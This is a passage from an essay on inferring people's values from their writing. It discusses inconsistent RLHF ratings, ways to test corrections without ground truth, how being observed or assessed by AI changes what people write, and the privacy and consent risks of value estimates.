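So far v has stood for something definite, but some people may have no settled view for an analyst to recover. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which companies train chatbots on people's ratings. They distinguish genuine preferences from two weaker kinds of answer. A non-attitude is an answer that someone with no opinion gives because they were asked. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

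Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency: repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. In one set of ratings, they found 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings and classified them partly by whether the content gave people anything to have a view about.

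In a second set, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. But the more consistent raters judged the requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so an analyst who kept only those raters would be changing whose values count.

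Values such as benevolence should be more stable than opinions about a chatbot's greeting. But a woman who has never had to choose between her family's traditions and the welfare of strangers may not have a settled ranking of the two. In the formula, her v would change with the setting, and the analyst couldn't separate that change from the effect of a × m. A program that assumes a single v will still produce a number for her, though reporting that she has no settled priority would be more accurate.

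Consistency doesn't prove sincerity either. A man who always presents himself as generous could pass all four tests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who consistently understands a question differently from everyone else could also pass them.

### Substitutes for ground truth

Researchers can still test parts of a correction without knowing anyone's sincere values.

| Substitute | What it could refute | What it could not show |
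|---|---|---|
| A declared reference setting | A correction that fails to predict how people write in that setting | That the setting is free of pressure |
| A range of estimates | The claim that a result doesn't depend on the assumptions | Which assumption is right |
| Held-out private choices | A correction that makes predictions worse | What people wanted when they chose |
| Randomised audiences | The claim that the audience has no effect | Which audience gets the sincere version |
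| People's verdicts on their profiles | A profile that misreads the facts of someone's life | That a profile people like is accurate |

**Declared reference.** An analyst can make a more limited claim, which is enough for some purposes, by reporting a woman's benevolence "as it would appear in her diary" instead of what she really values. Other researchers can then collect diaries and check whether the corrected scores from public posts are closer to the diary scores than the raw scores are.

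In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show how much the range of possible estimates can depend on one assumption. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If nobody reacts against the default, 40% would agree under either rule, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% follow the default, so the share who truly prefer to agree is between 40% and 65%. If some people do react against it, the range widens to between 5% and 100%.

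The same method could work for a view that 40% of people express anonymously and 65% express under their own names, as long as people are randomly assigned to the two conditions. It assumes that people who say the same thing in both conditions mean it, so it fails if they flatter themselves in both. The analyst also has to decide that the audience affects only what people express. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what that person wants, so neither choice is a distortion. The dispute over which self to describe is partly about whether a man's boss changes what he wants, like the season, or only what he expresses, like the default.

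If one of the three settings is free of pressure, the woman's benevolence in the first table is between 3 and 5, and the man's is exactly 4. An analyst can't tell from these ranges which of them is more benevolent, but can still say that both are more benevolent than someone who never scores above 2.

**Held-out private choices.** A correction that predicts anonymous donations worse than the raw scores do is a poor guide to what people will do. Good predictions are less informative than they seem, however. Suppose that

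donation = b × v + c × m

If the analyst subtracts k × m from every v, she can add b × k to c and predict the same donations. To determine k, she has to assume that image concern has no effect on anonymous giving, so that c is zero. That assumption is plausible, but people who give to think well of themselves would violate it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a related result from economics, that some predictions about behaviour in new conditions are possible even when the data don't determine people's preferences.

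**Randomised audiences.** Assigning readers at random can show how much more pressure a manager puts on writers than a friend does, but not how much either exerts. Estimating the pressure from each requires another assumption. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses response times to infer people's true preferences when all their choices are distorted, some towards one option and some towards the other. The method requires the two distortions to be equally strong, which would be hard to justify for a manager and a friend.

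Showing people their profiles is a good way to find misread jokes and missing topics, but a weaker test of whether the profile is right overall. After seeing what a chatbot had inferred about them, 13 of the 20 participants in Yun and colleagues' study were convinced that AI can understand human values, even though the chatbot's scores matched their own answers only moderately well. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on an AI's explanations.

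Sammy Martin, in a reply to Armstrong's essay, suggests comparing what people approve of with what they do, because a bias that affects only one will show up as a difference between them. A man who approves of saving but never saves may be short-sighted, or he may approve of saving because he thinks he ought to. Martin accepts that researchers would still need to label some examples of bias.

A stricter test would give each person several unlabelled profiles in random order, including their corrected profile, their uncorrected one and a stranger's. If people can't tell their corrected profile from a stranger's, the corrected profile is probably too vague to be useful. If they prefer the uncorrected profile, the correction may have failed, or they may like the version of themselves they show to others.

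## When writers know they are being modelled

Once people learn that a system estimates their values from their writing, the system becomes part of their audience. A correction learned from posts and messages they wrote before they knew this may not fit what they write afterwards.

### How posting changed under observation

*Observer Effect in Social Media Use* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared people's Facebook posts from before and after they knew researchers were reading. The participants were American information workers who joined a workplace study in 2018 and agreed to share their Facebook data, which went back almost seven years on average. The researchers analysed the 316 people with at least 60 days of data after joining.

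One person's posts are too sparse to forecast, so Saha and colleagues sorted people into five groups by personality, cognitive ability, mood and sleep. They forecast how much each group would have posted without the study, and treated the difference between this forecast and what the group actually posted as the effect of being observed.

| Group | People | First two weeks | First 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
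| Conscientious, less open to experience | 60 | −44% | No clear change |
| High cognitive ability, low neuroticism | 66 | −26% | No clear change |
| Anxious, introverted | 44 | +36% | +17% |
| Extraverted, agreeable, conscientious | 97 | +70% | +24% |
| Very open to experience | 49 | No clear change | +8% |

Weighting the groups by size gives an overall rise of about 14% in the first two weeks. Adjusting everyone's figures for that rise would make them less accurate for the first two groups.

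Saha and colleagues repeated the analysis for 150 random dates before people joined and found almost no significant changes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they had no comparison group, and people joined between January and July 2018. That March, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, which may have affected how some of them posted.

Four of the five groups also used words such as "I" and "me" less often after enrolling. The extraverted group swore less, while the very open group swore more. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers compared language before and after enrolment without a forecast and tested dozens of word categories, some of which would change by chance. Still, a model that counts words could wrongly classify such changes as changes in values. In the Reddit data, people who swore less scored higher on conservation,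 so the extraverted group might seem to value order more than before.

Saha and colleagues propose measuring these deviations for groups of people with similar traits and including them in the models. They also recommend redoing studies of old posts with such corrections before anyone uses the results to intervene in people's lives. They did not test a correction, which would require a personality questionnaire from every writer and would have to change over time, since two groups returned to normal after the first weeks. It might also apply only when the observers are researchers whom people have volunteered to help, because, as Saha and colleagues point out, an employer or a platform could affect writers differently.

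### Presenting oneself to an AI

People also have ideas about what an AI reader will favour. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of whom were applying, or imagined they were applying, for something such as a job or a college place. Those who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a person to.

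One study included people who described themselves without any assessor. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting an AI therefore raised the average more than twice as much as expecting a human did. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would pass with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of them would probably have crossed that threshold just by answering twice, so the type of assessor may not account for the whole 27%.

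The shift depended on what people believed about the AI. In another experiment, participants ranked eight qualities by how well each one described them. Those who first had to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition ranked the analytical qualities lower than even the people facing a human assessor did. A correction for an AI reader could therefore go out of date whenever news or rumours change what people think the AI rewards.

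In exploratory analyses, Goergen and colleagues found that people gave less weight to ethical and social considerations when they expected an AI assessor instead of a human one. If that carries over to writing, people would seem less benevolent when they expect an AI reader than when they expect a human one. Subtracting the amount by which people exaggerate their kindness when writing for humans could then make the estimate of their benevolence too low.

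Most of these participants were trying to be selected, which gave them a reason to perform. But people may change their behaviour even without that incentive. In five experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play a game in which they responded to a proposed split of money, and found that they behaved differently when they knew their decisions would train an AI.

### Whether people treat chatbots as private

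An analyst who can't get someone's messages to friends might ask for their chatbot conversations instead. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people they trusted. Only 25% of respondents knew that law enforcement can subpoena these chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy tools, so it has an interest in such findings. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people interviewed by a bot said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be observing or evaluating them.

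But people can feel free of judgment without believing that a chat is private. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). The users' average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

The survey also suggests that these chats contain little about some values. Almost everyone used ChatGPT to look things up, but only 19% discussed politics with it and 9% religion. A model that treated silence as indifference would underestimate how much tradition matters to many users.

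Some chats also have human readers. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared a chatbot account and interviewed 36. Thirty of the interviewees admitted reading other people's chats. Users who expected this avoided sensitive subjects, wrote more politely or deleted their chats, and some opened a separate account for private questions. Others performed for their co-users. One participant polished their requests for English practice to make their English look better. Another asked the chatbot whether a girlfriend was at fault in an argument, and the girlfriend read the question and objected. An analyst who sees only the log may not know that several people share the account.

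People write differently to a chatbot than to a person. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents and to chatbots. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how informative or emotional they were. A model that treats politeness as a sign of conformity could therefore underestimate a person's conformity from chatbot logs. However, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that users still matched ChatGPT's style about as much as people match each other's.

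What people type to a chatbot may also not be what they think. In Hong, Chen and colleagues' *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026), six people used AI characters to work out their opinions before a discussion. One of them compared the process to a maths solution, where others need only the answer and not the mistakes along the way. If an analyst scores such a chat, she may attribute to its writer an argument he tried and rejected. (The same person said that getting replies from three AI characters at once felt like being judged on Facebook.)

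Chatbot logs can still add evidence about subjects that people hide from everyone they know, but an analyst should treat the chatbot as another audience that influences what people write.

### Why a correction can stop working

Suppose a group's true average benevolence score is 4.0 (an invented number), and its members express their benevolence accurately in private messages as long as they think only friends will read them. Then they learn that a system scores both their posts and their messages.

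| | Public posts | Private messages | Gap | Posts corrected with this gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before people know | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| After people know | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4.3 |

If the analyst keeps using the old gap of 0.5, her estimate is 4.1, which is slightly too high. If she updates the correction with new data, as good practice normally requires, the estimate rises to 4.3. Updating makes the estimate less accurate because people are now performing in the messages she uses as her standard.

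If the system trusts private messages more than posts, someone who wants to seem kind has the most to gain by sounding kind in private. The system is also an extra observer, and adding one can leave existing observers, such as the person's friends, worse informed.

One solution is to ask people for permission to use texts they wrote before they had heard of the system. This gets their consent without affecting how they wrote, but it works only once for each person. The texts go out of date as people change, and some people will delete messages before handing over the rest, as the students in Singapore did with their Facebook posts.

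### Consent and exposure

Private chats include other people's messages, and the person who donates a chat can't consent for everyone in it. But requiring everyone's consent would leave few group chats to study. If each person independently has a 70% chance of agreeing, an analyst could use 70% of the chats with one other person, but only 17% of those with five others. The remaining chats would probably come from unusually trusting groups. Deleting the others' messages protects them better, but then an analyst can't learn anything about the writer's values from a reply such as "exactly, I'd have done the same".

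Group chats may also include bots that read messages. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), an earlier study found that many users underestimated how much data these bots can access, and that even well-informed users usually kept using them. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research showing that people make little use of chatbots' privacy controls and often misunderstand what happens when they delete data or opt out of training. Ticking a consent box is therefore weak evidence that someone knew what they were agreeing to.

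Permission to read a text also doesn't cover every use of it. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the norms of the setting it came from. A woman may willingly tell her sister that she dislikes her boss, but passing that information to an employer's software breaks the norms under which she shared it.

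Tran and colleagues used this theory to design short scenarios in which someone obtained the participant's ChatGPT conversations. Each of the 300 participants judged 30 scenarios. Asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing personal details each made the sharing seem more acceptable or less worrying, but who received the data and why made no detectable difference. The effects were small. Even when a hospital received the data with all three safeguards in place, the estimated appropriateness rating was only about 41 out of 100. The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants may have skimmed them after the first few. Of the three safeguards, an audience correction can't easily offer full anonymity, because the analyst has to link one person's public and private texts.

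The corrected estimate can be more dangerous to a writer than the texts, because it may reveal what the writer has carefully hidden. It can also harm people who are hiding nothing. Suppose that 200 of a regime's 10,000 officials secretly oppose it, and that a system correctly classifies 90% of opponents and 90% of supporters. It will flag 180 opponents and 980 supporters as opponents, so 84% of the people it flags will be loyal.

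Refusing to take part isn't always safe either. In the earlier example of people deciding whether to share private messages, four fifths of those who refused had a large gap between their public and private writing. An employer who knew this could treat a refusal as a sign that someone had something to hide, so whoever uses the estimates should not learn who refused.

### Partial remedies and what they cost

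**Keeping the text on the device.** As ilsoftware.it's *DuckDuckGo lancia l'allarme* notes, people can run a language model on their own computer without sending their text to a remote server. Such a model is usually smaller, though, and the fairly small model behind Value Faces already misread jokes. Researchers who receive only scores can't check for such mistakes. No published study appears to have measured how much running the model locally reduces the accuracy of value estimates.

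A company can offer a weaker version of this protection by scoring texts on its own servers. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers ran classifiers on users' conversations without otherwise analysing the contents or storing them for the study. This limits what the researchers see, but the company may still hold the conversations.

The device can also add random noise to each score before sending it. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The average for 1,000 people would still be accurate to within about 0.14 points, compared with 0.06 without noise. But only a fifth of the variation in individual scores would reflect real differences between people, so the method is nearly useless for correcting one person's estimate, though it suits research on groups.

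Rewriting a text to remove names and distinctive phrases makes the writer harder to identify but may also remove evidence of their values. The closest available figure comes from Zhang and Yu, who had a language model rewrite customers' messages in a different style. Another model's accuracy in classifying what the customers wanted then fell by 1.9%. The loss could be larger for values, which people often express through tone.

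Letting people inspect the estimate of their values helps to catch mistakes, but people who see the estimate may change what they write next. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a privacy panel in a chatbot made several participants more cautious, and one began removing or faking private information. That protects people, but an analyst who doesn't know which details are false will draw wrong conclusions from them.

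Letting people correct their estimated scores can reduce the average error but bias the group's average. Suppose everyone's true score for benevolence is 4.0, and the system gives half of them 3.5 and the other half 4.5. If only those with the lower score complain, and the system changes their scores to 4.0, the average error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the group's average rises from the correct 4.0 to 4.25. Keeping the original estimates alongside the corrected ones would let researchers measure this bias, although some people will want the originals deleted.

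**Letting people withhold it** gives the most protection, but it leaves the analyst with a sample of people who have less to hide. It also works only where people can refuse without punishment. If police can force a dissident to unlock her phone, they can read any score stored on it, so it is safer for her if no score is calculated.
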